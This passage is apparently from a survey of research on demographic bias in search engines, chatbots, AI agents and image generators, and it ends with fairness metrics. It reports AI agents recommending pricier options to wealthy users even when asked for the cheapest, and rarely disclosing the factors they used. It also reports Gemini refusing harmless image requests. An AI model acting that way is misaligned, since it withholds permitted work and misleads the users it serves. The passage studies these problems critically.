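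Search engines can block suggestions for far more than names. For *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) typed "Why are … so" with the names of 146 social groups into Google and Baidu, the main Chinese search engine. Google suggested nothing for the seven groups defined by sexual orientation and offered suggestions for only about a third of the 30 ethnic and regional groups. Baidu blocked much less. Among the completions that were about the group named in the question, a language model rated more than half as negative in nearly every category.

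The high share of negative completions partly reflects the wording of the question, since people who ask why a group is "so" something are often complaining. Where no suggestions appeared, Google may have blocked them, or too few people may have typed the queries. If Google did block them, it avoided repeating insults about gay people but also withheld any useful suggestions.

Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2024), in *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions*, used a wider range of openings. For each of four groups (white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people), they typed 84 phrases such as "can a black man" into YouTube. They did this three times from five American states in the summer of 2023, without logging in, and found little variation between places or dates. After removing duplicates and suggestions that were not about people, they had 241 left and sorted 217 of them by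 theme. The largest themes were talent in music, dance or sport (47) and cultural heritage (45).

All six suggestions about hygiene and all four about money concerned Black people. Suggestions about Black people also included "run like a black man is chasing you". White people were stereotyped less often, mostly as bad dancers or athletes.

To interpret the suggestions, the researchers watched about ten of the top videos for each one, which often changed how they understood it. "Black woman can't buy a dress" led to a video criticising a shop for how it treated a Black customer. The researchers connect "How often should a black man wash his hair" with an old stereotype about cleanliness, but acknowledge that it may come from Black men looking for advice on textured hair. Someone who sees only the suggestion misses this context. The audit is good evidence of what YouTube could suggest, but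 not of how often users saw it, because the researchers chose the openings and counted each suggestion once.

Looking only at the first few suggestions can also give a different result from looking further. Haak and Schaer collected Google's suggestions for the names of 55 German politicians, 35 of them men, over two days in February 2022. They added each letter of the alphabet to every name, then typed the resulting suggestions back in, up to eight levels deep. This produced 21,407 suggestions, which they cleaned and sorted into three groups: political, personal and location-related.

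Earlier studies that used only the top suggestions found fewer political ones for women politicians, but Haak and Schaer found that political topics made up a larger share of the suggestions for women than for men. Gender explained only 7% of the variation, and the result barely reached statistical significance ($p = 0.045$). The analysis also did not account for office. Current ministers got more political suggestions, so if the women in the sample were more likely than the men to be ministers, that could explain part of the difference. The study suggests that the earlier finding is less general than it seemed, but does not establish that Google favours women politicians.

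### Who appears in image results

Research on gender in image search began with jobs. In 2015, Matthew Kay and two colleagues compared Google's pictures of various occupations with the actual workforce and found that the pictures exaggerated stereotypes. *Representativeness and face-ism* (Ulloa, Richter and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of women appearing too often in results for "nurse" and too rarely in those for "doctor". Kay's team also found that changing the mix of pictures shifted people's estimates of the share of women in a job by about 7%. A similar study in 2020 found no improvement.

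Ulloa and colleagues extended the question to Google, Bing, Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex. In March 2021 they had 240 automated browsers search for terms such as "person" and "intelligent person" in English. Women were underrepresented in the results for these neutral terms. The pictures also tended to show more of women's bodies and focus more closely on men's faces. Earlier experiments had found that people rate someone as more intelligent and assertive when the face fills more of the picture.

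In 2022, Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio found that image searches for "person" in the local language returned a larger share of men in countries with more gender inequality. In their experiments, people who saw more male-dominated results were more likely to think of a man as the typical worker in an unfamiliar job and to prefer a man for it. In 2024, Douglas Guilbeault and five colleagues compared over a million online images with text and found stronger gender associations in the images. Women were also more underrepresented in the images than in census data. These studies extended the research from measuring bias in images to examining whether the images make people's beliefs more biased.

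### Younger women and older men

A search engine could show equal numbers of men and women and still portray them differently. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied age in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. The women looked younger than the men on every platform.

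Make-up and photo filters might make women look younger than they are, so the researchers also used pictures of celebrities whose real ages were public. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These gaps probably reflect whom the entertainment industry hires, but the researchers found the same pattern in Google's results for 3,495 social categories, including ordinary jobs.

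The American census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. To compare the census with Google's pictures, the researchers matched 867 of the categories to census occupations and grouped them by industry, since the census did not provide age and gender together for individual occupations. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in the census but younger in the pictures. The gap in the pictures was wider for jobs with higher status and pay, though these correlations were very weak (about 0.1).

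The researchers then ran an experiment, which 459 Americans completed. For each of 22 occupations, some participants searched Google for a picture of someone in that occupation, uploaded it and estimated the average age of people who do that job. The others searched for things like apples and guitars before making the same estimate. Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation.

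That figure overstates the effect of the search, because participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thought of a job as one for young women may have picked a young woman. The comparison group, which saw no pictures of workers, gives a better estimate. People in that group guessed ages 2.15 years younger for jobs they thought women usually did, and searching for pictures widened this gap by 0.84 years. The effect is modest, and the study measured it immediately after the search.

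The last part of the study tested whether ChatGPT had the same bias. In June 2024 the researchers asked a small version of the model, GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names matched for things like popularity and ethnicity. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

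The researchers then had the model score all of its nearly 40,000 résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored above young men.

The older applicants usually had more experience, so giving them higher scores is not unfair in itself. The stronger evidence of bias is that the model gave women less experience when it knew only their names and occupations. Employers who used the model only to score real résumés would avoid this problem, but job seekers who asked it to draft one might not, although they would presumably correct their own age and experience. Newer models may behave differently.

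### Women in parliament, and in the pictures of it

Parliaments are a useful test of gender bias in image search because the share of women in each one is public. Rohrbach and colleagues searched Google Images in August 2023 for the names of 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries, adding the word "person" in the local language to get results showing people instead of buildings. Software classified the gender of 58,343 people in 6,363 pictures, and its classifications agreed well with those made by hand in a check of 300 cases.

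On average, women made up 29.2% of the people pictured for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper ones, close to their share of seats. But they were significantly underrepresented in the images for 20 chambers, including the US Senate (by 5.8 percentage points), and significantly overrepresented for 21. The difference was not significant for the other 43, including the US House of Representatives.

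A larger audit in March 2024 covered 20 chambers in 11 countries and used 20 automated browsers at once to average out random variation. It found lower shares of women, at 22.5% for lower chambers and 27.0% for upper ones. A chamber with ten percentage points more women than another had only about five points more women in its Google image results.

The researchers then tested a more extreme skew. They showed 304 Americans and 303 Britons a mock page of Google image results for their own lower house, with a ratio of women to men of either 1:1 or 1:9. People who saw the 1:9 page underestimated women's share of seats by 10.9 percentage points on average, while those who saw the balanced page were off by 0.09 points.

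A further experiment with 781 Americans also varied race. Compared with a balanced page, a page with few women lowered estimates of women's share by 11.5 points, and a page with few non-white politicians lowered estimates of their share by 10.6 points. People who gave lower estimates also tended to think that candidates from the group were less likely to win and that politicians cared less about people like themselves, though the second pattern did not hold among Republicans.

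The evidence for the effect on estimates is strong because participants were randomly assigned to the pages they saw. The evidence linking those estimates to views about winning is weaker, since people who think few women hold office may differ in other ways. Participants also had to look at the page for 20 seconds and answered soon afterwards, so they may have treated the page as a hint.

Real results are also much less skewed than the 1:9 page. Cutting the share of women by 40 points, from half to a tenth, lowered estimates by about 11 points. If smaller skews have proportionally smaller effects, the 5.8-point shortfall for the US Senate would lower estimates by about 1.6 points. Nobody has tested whether the effects are proportional, or whether they add up over repeated searches.

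### What each reference point implies

If the reference point is equal shares, Google underrepresents women in both audits. A search engine could meet this standard by re-ranking its results so that half the people shown were women. The argument for this is that pictures influence who seems to belong in politics, and that results which copy past inequality may help prolong it. The drawback is that the results would mislead someone who wants to know what a parliament looks like. Rohrbach and colleagues add that equality could apply to race, ethnicity and religion as well as gender, and a page of ten pictures cannot balance all of them.

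Measured against the actual share of seats held by women, Google does well on average but badly for about half of the chambers. Enforcing this standard would mean showing more women for 20 chambers and fewer for 21. Many people who object to results that underrepresent women would be uncomfortable about correcting those that overrepresent them, which suggests that accuracy is not their only concern.

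Another way to judge the pictures is by what people believe after seeing them. In the first experiment, people who saw the balanced page estimated women's share of seats almost exactly, even though the page showed a larger share of women than actually held seats. This does not prove that balanced pictures inform people best, because a balanced page led to slight overestimates in the second experiment, and neither experiment included a page with the true proportions.

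Whether image search should mirror the workforce or portray men and women alike matters less for age, because men and women in the American workforce are about the same age. The images cannot be defended as reflecting reality in industries where they reverse the real age difference between men and women.

For historical pictures, it may be unclear which population to compare the results with. Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025), in *Invisible in Search?*, collected Google's top 50 pictures of Holocaust victims from 35 locations. They expected to find more women and children than men, because museums and memorials often emphasise women and children, but the results were mostly of men and often showed victims in the setting of the atrocities. One could compare these pictures with the people who were killed, the photographs that survive, or how museums now remember the victims, and each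 comparison could lead to a different judgement.

### Answers written by AI

Search engines increasingly put an answer written by a language model above the list of links. Google calls its version AI Overviews. According to the 2025 ruling, Google does not use clicks and queries in the initial training of its Gemini models, but uses some "Search data" in the later training of a model that writes these answers. The evidence in court did not establish what kind of data this was or how much it mattered. Clicks can still affect the answer indirectly if the model relies on pages that the search engine ranked partly by clicks.

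A list of ten links at least shows users that several sources exist, while a written answer may combine sources into one paragraph without showing which ones the model left out. Users who are satisfied with the paragraph click on fewer pages, so the search engine gets less data about the quality of those pages.

Audits of these answers have so far focused on accuracy. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), by Desheng Hu and colleagues, examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. When Google showed both an AI Overview and a snippet quoted from a web page, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. Only 11% of the AI Overviews included medical safeguards, such as advice to see a doctor. Mistakes on these topics mainly affect pregnant women and new parents, but the audit did not test whether other users get better answers.

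A 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC examined chatbots' answers to questions about the news. Journalists working in 14 languages judged about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The problems occurred across languages and countries, not only among speakers of less common languages. Unlike the image audits, the study did not record which people the answers mentioned or how they described them.

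## Chatbots and image generators

Two people who ask a chatbot the same question can get different answers. Some of the variation is chance, because chatbots usually pick each word at random according to its probability. Some may depend on who is asking, but users cannot tell because they don't see each other's answers. To separate the two, researchers use counterfactual tests, which change only a marker of the user's group, such as a name, and compare many answers. Any remaining difference is not necessarily bias, because people often tell a chatbot about themselves hoping to get an answer that suits them.

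### How a chatbot comes to treat users differently

Some differences come from associations in the training text, which includes what people have written about women, men and ethnic groups. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, gives an example in which the user's whole message was "What is 44:4". An unfinished version of GPT-4o mini told a user called Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told a user called Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished version told both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

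Preference tuning can add to such associations or weaken them. People or models compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. If answers $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The developers then train the chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer $y$ is

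$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its old probability and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brisk style and 40% a gentle one, and the chatbot used to give each half the time. The raters' odds are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chatbot's odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it is brisk 98% of the time. If the 40% come mostly from one group of users, that group loses the style it prefers, even though the raters were honest and the reward model was accurate.

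It therefore matters who the raters are. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of Americans, and found that tuning on human feedback had moved the models towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. Joel Mire and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward models predicted human preferences less accurately for texts in African American English (AAE) and tended to score such texts lower.

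Finally, a chatbot may have information about the user. Eloundou and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because its memory feature had stored it from an earlier conversation. Users can also write a profile of themselves. The product adds this information to the text the model uses to predict its answer, so it can affect the answer even when it is irrelevant. Users who provide no name or profile still reveal something about themselves through their dialect, spelling and choice of topic.

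### Dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested what models associate with African American English when nobody mentions race. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in the dialect and a translation of each into mainstream English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" in place of "I be". They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". Since the two versions meant the same thing, any difference had to come from the dialect. Unrelated tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

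When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For people who wrote in African American English, its top adjectives included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the 12 models, these covert associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in a series of experiments that began in 1933.

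The models also matched speakers of African American English (AAE) with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used AAE and 62.1% of those who used mainstream English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for AAE users and 22.8% for mainstream English users. These gaps cannot be reasonable tailoring, because a defendant's dialect is not evidence of guilt. However, the figures do not predict real verdicts, since no court tries cases this way.

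To see what preference tuning does to these stereotypes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the models' top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: asked about the writer of an AAE text | −1.15 | −1.03 |

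The change in the covert stereotypes was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues argue that people recognise open racism and train models to avoid it, while few developers know to look for prejudice against a dialect. The explanation is plausible, although GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in other ways, and the comparison was too small to rule out a modest improvement. Larger models understood AAE better but had stronger covert stereotypes.

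The newest model in that study dates from June 2023. Later work suggests that dialect prejudice persists but is not always hidden. In 2025 Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found that language models discriminated against speakers of German dialects, and that telling a model someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing it the dialect itself. One possible reason is that developers have put a lot of work into what models write about African Americans but very little into what they write about groups such as Bavarians. Spoken accents cause a similar problem. Schlosser (2026) reported in *Accent bias* that models gave lower scores to Chinese and Nigerian speakers.

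### Names

OpenAI's study used real ChatGPT conversations rather than constructed tests. Eloundou and colleagues took the first messages of 1.1 million conversations and had six models answer them as if the user had a typically female or male name, or a name typical of one of four ethnic groups. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of answers, without being shown which name went with which answer, and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype.

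Answers vary by chance, so some pairs will look stereotyped even if names have no effect. If a chatbot suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, regardless of the user's name, it will suggest teaching to the woman and engineering to the man in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse in another quarter. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this case.

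The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model on random English messages. It was highest for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when GPT-3.5 wrote stories. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. In four models, the last stage of training, which can include preference tuning, reduced the bias by a factor of 3 to 12. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the answers.

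These low rates are compatible with the much larger effects in academic studies. Most messages to a chatbot give it little opportunity to stereotype, so the average over all messages can be low even when some kinds of request produce stereotypes more often. If stories made up 2% of chats and had a rate of 2%, they would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate. Academic researchers usually pick tasks where they expect to find bias. OpenAI's method kept the user's message the same and changed only the name, so it could not detect a reaction to dialect or writing style, which Hofmann and colleagues tested. OpenAI's study also covered only English and only the first message of each conversation.

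Using GPT-4o as the judge was another limitation. Its ratings agreed well with people's for gender (a correlation of 0.86) but less well for stereotypes about Black people (0.67) and Hispanic people (0.34), so the results for race are less certain. Even a rate of 0.1% would affect 150,000 answers a day if a service answered a billion messages a day and knew the user's name for 15% of them.

Some of the differences look like attempts to be helpful. For example, chatbots were more likely to recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. That may suit some users, but a name is weak evidence of what someone wants to eat, and users can easily state a preference.

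### Stories for children

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, propose a principle for distinguishing tailored stories from biased ones. If a user has not mentioned a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities or roles in the child's stories. The principle allows a story about astronomy for a girl who loves astronomy, but not routinely giving sons stories about astronomy and daughters stories about kindness.

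In one study, researchers asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a son or a daughter and analysed 62,873 of them. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency, such as acting and achieving, and 6.7% fewer about communion, such as caring and belonging, than stories for daughters. The direction was consistent across models, but the effect was small. Agency words appeared 34.9 times per thousand words in stories for sons and 32.1 times in stories for daughters, a difference of less than half a word in a 150-word story. No parent would notice that in one story, and whether it matters over hundreds depends on how children take in stories, which the study did not test. Word counts also cannot establish that the girls' stories offered fewer roles.

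A larger imbalance appears when the user gives no hint of gender. In the University of Washington study *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story about a talking animal, such as a bear or cat. About 1,300 people had completed a nearly identical story for an earlier project.

| Words for the animal | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 40.6% | 39.9% |
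| Feminine | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| Neutral, or only the animal's name | 57.2% | 46.7% |

The models often avoided giving the animal a gender, perhaps because developers had trained them to. Finkley and colleagues argue that this neutrality helps erase female characters. But even among stories that gave the animal a gender, 25% of the people's animals were female, compared with 5% of the models'. The people were mostly readers of a data journalism site and may not be typical, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

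Tailoring cannot explain this result because the models knew nothing about the reader. When a system does assign a gender, it picks "he" 18 times as often as "she". That is harder to defend than calling a pig "it", which could be justified as the literal reading of the prompt.

### Blame

Bias against men has received less attention. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a test built from 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. In one, a user who runs an urban apiary with a partner has diverted the money meant for the bees' winter sugar. Each scenario has one version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman".

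In conflicts between partners, the ten models put the full blame on men more often than on women, by an average of 23 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fully blamed men in 90% of cases and women in 68%. Women also got more empathy and more possible explanations for their behavior. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the average gap was only 6 points.

Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 instead, the gaps ran in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Human annotators who did not know the user's gender also mostly agreed with Gemini.

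The gap in full blame was larger for invading a partner's privacy (26 points), where physical strength hardly matters, than for minor violence (19 points). If men who threaten their partners are more dangerous on average, that would justify a stronger warning about violence, but it would not explain this pattern.

In the conflicts between partners, changing the user from a man to a woman also changed the partner from a woman to a man. The models may therefore have been protecting women as victims as much as condemning men as wrongdoers, though either way the user gets a different verdict for the same behaviour. The public scenarios changed only the user's gender, so their smaller gap is the better estimate of how models treat men.

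Preference tuning may contribute to gender bias. In a comparison of small Qwen models, versions tuned to follow instructions were often harsher on men than the untuned version, but still gentle with women. OpenAI found that the last stage of training reduced gender stereotypes, so tuning can evidently reduce one kind of bias and increase another. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) also found that, in six model families, judgements of whether a sentence described something fair changed with the gender and pronouns in it.

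### Shopping with a user's private data

An AI agent can act for a user as well as answer questions, often with access to the user's email. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether such agents recommend more expensive products to richer people. The researchers created 32 fictional users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each user made the same kind of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Prices never changed, so the agent could affect the cost only by choosing which options to recommend.

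Over 325,000 trials, 8 of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthy users. The table shows the difference in average recommended price between wealthy and poor users for some of the models.

| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
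| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Most of the difference came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Access to private data raised the average flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users, compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user.

When the agents could read only the user's inbox, without a profile stating the user's wealth, the gap for flights was still about a third as large on average. For Claude Opus 4.8, it was $248 after just two emails, larger than with the full profile, probably because agents tended to open the financial emails first. Hiding the financial part of the profile nearly removed the gap. Hiding other parts, such as the user's job, usually left it in place and in one case raised it by 40%.

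Priyanshu and colleagues concede that some of this may be good service, since a wealthy traveller might welcome a better seat and a poor one a cheap ticket. But this doesn't justify the difference when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. When asked for this, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, and the agents rarely disclosed using any factor other than price. The gap shrank to about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and giving a maximum price in dollars brought it close to zero for most of the capable models.

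The wealthy lose money in these examples, but the poor can lose too. The agents directed richer applicants to higher-ranked doctoral programmes and poorer ones to programmes with full funding. They also offered poorer users insurance with less cover. A person with little money may want full funding, but would probably also like to know about the higher-ranked programmes. An agent that leaves them out makes that decision for the applicant, which is a form of allocative harm.

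Shopping is unlikely to be the only area affected. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents different social identities and compared their choices in identical situations. They found 506 cases of implicit bias across 17 areas of everyday life, but they were looking for as many cases as possible, so the number does not show how common such bias is. An agent playing a member of a social group may also behave differently from one serving a member of that group.

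### Financial advice in India

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, studied what a model assumes about a person's wealth when it has no evidence of it, unlike the agents in the shopping tests. Mahajan had GPT-4o write 31,734 pieces of financial advice for fictional Indians who differed in gender, caste, education and other traits. The model also had to estimate each person's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice.

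It estimated that men started with 60.1% more than women on average. But the median starting estimate was only 8% higher for men (27,000 rupees compared with 25,000), so a minority of profiles with very high estimates account for most of the average gap. The median estimate of monthly income after the advice differed more, at 18,000 rupees for men and 10,000 for women.

When the profile included the person's district, the average gap in starting resources fell to 2.5%. Age could explain much of the fall, because the profiles with districts covered only young people, while the others went up to age 70, where the gaps were largest. The comparison therefore does not establish Mahajan's conclusion that the model relies on gender when it lacks better information.

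The model also predicted that people from the Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded groups, would have about 114,000 rupees less after the advice than people in the General category. When a profile did not mention caste, the model's estimates were close to those for the General category.

Women more often got advice about saving, emergency funds and self-help groups, while men more often got advice about investing and starting a business. A language model made this comparison, and human reviewers agreed with 97% of the 200 assessments they checked. A simpler keyword count found little difference in topics, so the advice may differ more in emphasis than in subject.

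The model had made up the user's savings. Men in India do have more wealth than women on average, and cautious advice is sensible for someone with few savings, but a chatbot that guesses from gender or caste may give a woman with money to invest advice meant for someone without any. It can instead ask about her finances, as a human adviser who did not know them would. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones might ask more often or guess differently.

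### Elections and political slant

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six leading models on American election procedures and compared their answers in English and Spanish. A voter registration deadline is the same in either language, so a less accurate answer in Spanish would be a quality-of-service harm, not tailoring. In 2024, the AI Democracy Projects had found such a gap, with errors in just over half of chatbots' Spanish answers about voting and 43% of their English ones.

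Political opinions are harder to judge. Shortly before the American midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. If a chatbot leans towards one party, its advice could sway many people towards that party.

The oldest way to test a chatbot for political bias is to give it a political questionnaire, and most models have scored left of centre. In 2024, however, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models often gave different answers when they could reply in their own words instead of choosing from a list, and that small changes in wording also affected the answers. Few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so the results may be a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary conversations.

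Another approach is to ask people what bias they notice. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. For 18 of the questions, people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models. Both Republicans and Democrats noticed it, though Democrats saw a weaker slant. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant that people saw.

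Companies prefer to test whether a model treats both political sides alike. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and an essay supporting a Republican one. A model passes if it helps equally well with both. Anthropic's grader, itself a language model, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. OpenAI had reported a month earlier that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias, and that emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones, were the most likely to produce them.

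The public's ratings and the companies' tests do not necessarily conflict. A model may write equally good essays for both sides and still lean left when asked its opinion on gun control. Most conversations also have nothing to do with politics, which keeps the rate of bias across all answers low, as in OpenAI's study of names. But companies have an interest in looking neutral, and they chose both the questions and the graders.

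Even a company that wants a neutral chatbot has to decide what "neutral" means. The midpoint between the two main American parties differs from the political midpoint in Germany, and it moves over time. A chatbot could refuse all political questions, but then it could not explain a ballot measure to a voter. It could give each side equal space, but this misleads people when the evidence is much stronger on one side. If it follows the evidence, people who dispute that evidence will call it biased.

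Training a model for accuracy can still leave it with a political lean. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones and found that the models scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. More of the left-leaning statements may have been true, or they may only have resembled the true training statements in style.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality is impossible, but that developers can approximate it in ways that suit the situation, such as by presenting several reasonable views or disclosing that an answer has a slant. This approach is more useful than a single standard, but someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. The US government has nonetheless made ideological neutrality a condition for the language models it buys.

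### Image generators

An image generator has to fill in whatever the user leaves out. If someone asks for a picture of a judge without specifying gender or skin colour, the picture must still show both. Generators learn from captioned pictures, and if they produce only what is most typical of those pictures, they exaggerate the patterns in them.

In 2023 Bloomberg generated thousands of pictures of workers with Stable Diffusion. Women made up 34% of American judges but about 3% of the judges in the pictures. About 70% of the pictured fast-food workers had darker skin, although about 70% of American fast-food workers were white. The pictures were unfair by two standards, since they matched neither equal shares nor the actual workforce.

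Companies tried to correct this without retraining their models. In July 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator DALL-E 2 to produce a more varied set of people when a request didn't specify race or gender. Soon afterward, users asked for pictures of a person holding a sign, without specifying the words on it. Some of the signs said "black" or "female", which suggested that the system was adding such words to the requests.

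In February 2024, Google's attempt at this kind of correction produced historically inaccurate pictures. Its chatbot Gemini had just begun to generate pictures of people, and users found that it drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms, and American founding fathers and popes of the wrong race or sex. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within weeks of the launch. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

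Raghavan's explanation is simpler and fits the evidence better than the view of some critics, who took the episode as proof that Google wanted to rewrite history. A company with that agenda would be unlikely to choose to put Black men in Nazi uniforms. But the correction did reflect Google's judgment that variety was a better default than the patterns in its data, and Google applied that judgment in cases where almost nobody would agree with it.

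The right reference point depends on the request. For "a doctor", a user could reasonably expect either equal shares of each demographic group or the actual mix of doctors in some country. For "a German soldier in 1943", the right reference point is the historical record. Many requests fall between these two. An image of "a medieval English village" should show mostly white villagers if it is for a textbook, but perhaps not if it is for a fantasy novel, and the generator may not know which the user is writing. Google let Gemini generate people again in August 2024, at first only for paying subscribers.

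## How bias is measured and audited

Researchers who test a product for bias have to decide what to count, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. For example, an adults-only game might ask new users for a selfie, estimate their age and block anyone whose estimated age is under 18. There are at least four ways to define equal treatment of men and women in this case.

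### Four measures of fairness

Let $G$ be a user's group, let $Y=1$ if the user really is under 18, and let $\hat{Y}=1$ if the game blocks them. The simplest measure is equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, under which the game blocks the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b).$$

This ignores whether the blocks are correct. Equal error rates depend on the user's true age. Adults in both groups must run the same risk of a mistaken block (the false-positive rate), and minors in both groups must have the same chance of slipping through (the miss rate, or false-negative rate):

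$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=b),$$

$$P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, G=b).$$

Equal predictive value starts from the game's decision. Among the users it blocks, the share who really are minors must be the same in both groups:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=b).$$

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and three colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns individuals. If $X$ is what the system knows about a user from group $a$, it requires that

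$$P(\hat{Y}_{G\leftarrow a}=1 \mid X=x, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{G\leftarrow b}=1 \mid X=x, G=a).$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the game would have blocked the same person if they had belonged to group $b$. Nobody can observe this, so researchers calculate it from a causal model, a set of assumptions about what a person's group affects. For the selfie, the model would have to specify how the user's face would differ, and two reasonable models could produce different results.

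No measure suits every product. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Equal rates would also make little sense for the game if more boys than girls try to get in.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 1,000 female and 1,000 male users sign up for the game, and 20% of the female users and 50% of the male users are under 18.

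| | Female users | Male users |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 200 | 500 |
| Minors blocked | 160 | 400 |
| Adults blocked by mistake | 40 | 100 |
| Share of blocked users who are minors | 80% | 80% |
| Share of minors missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of adults blocked | 5% | 20% |

The game catches the same share of minors in both groups, and a block is equally likely to be correct. But an adult man is four times as likely as an adult woman to get locked out. Chouldechova's formula explains why:

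$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

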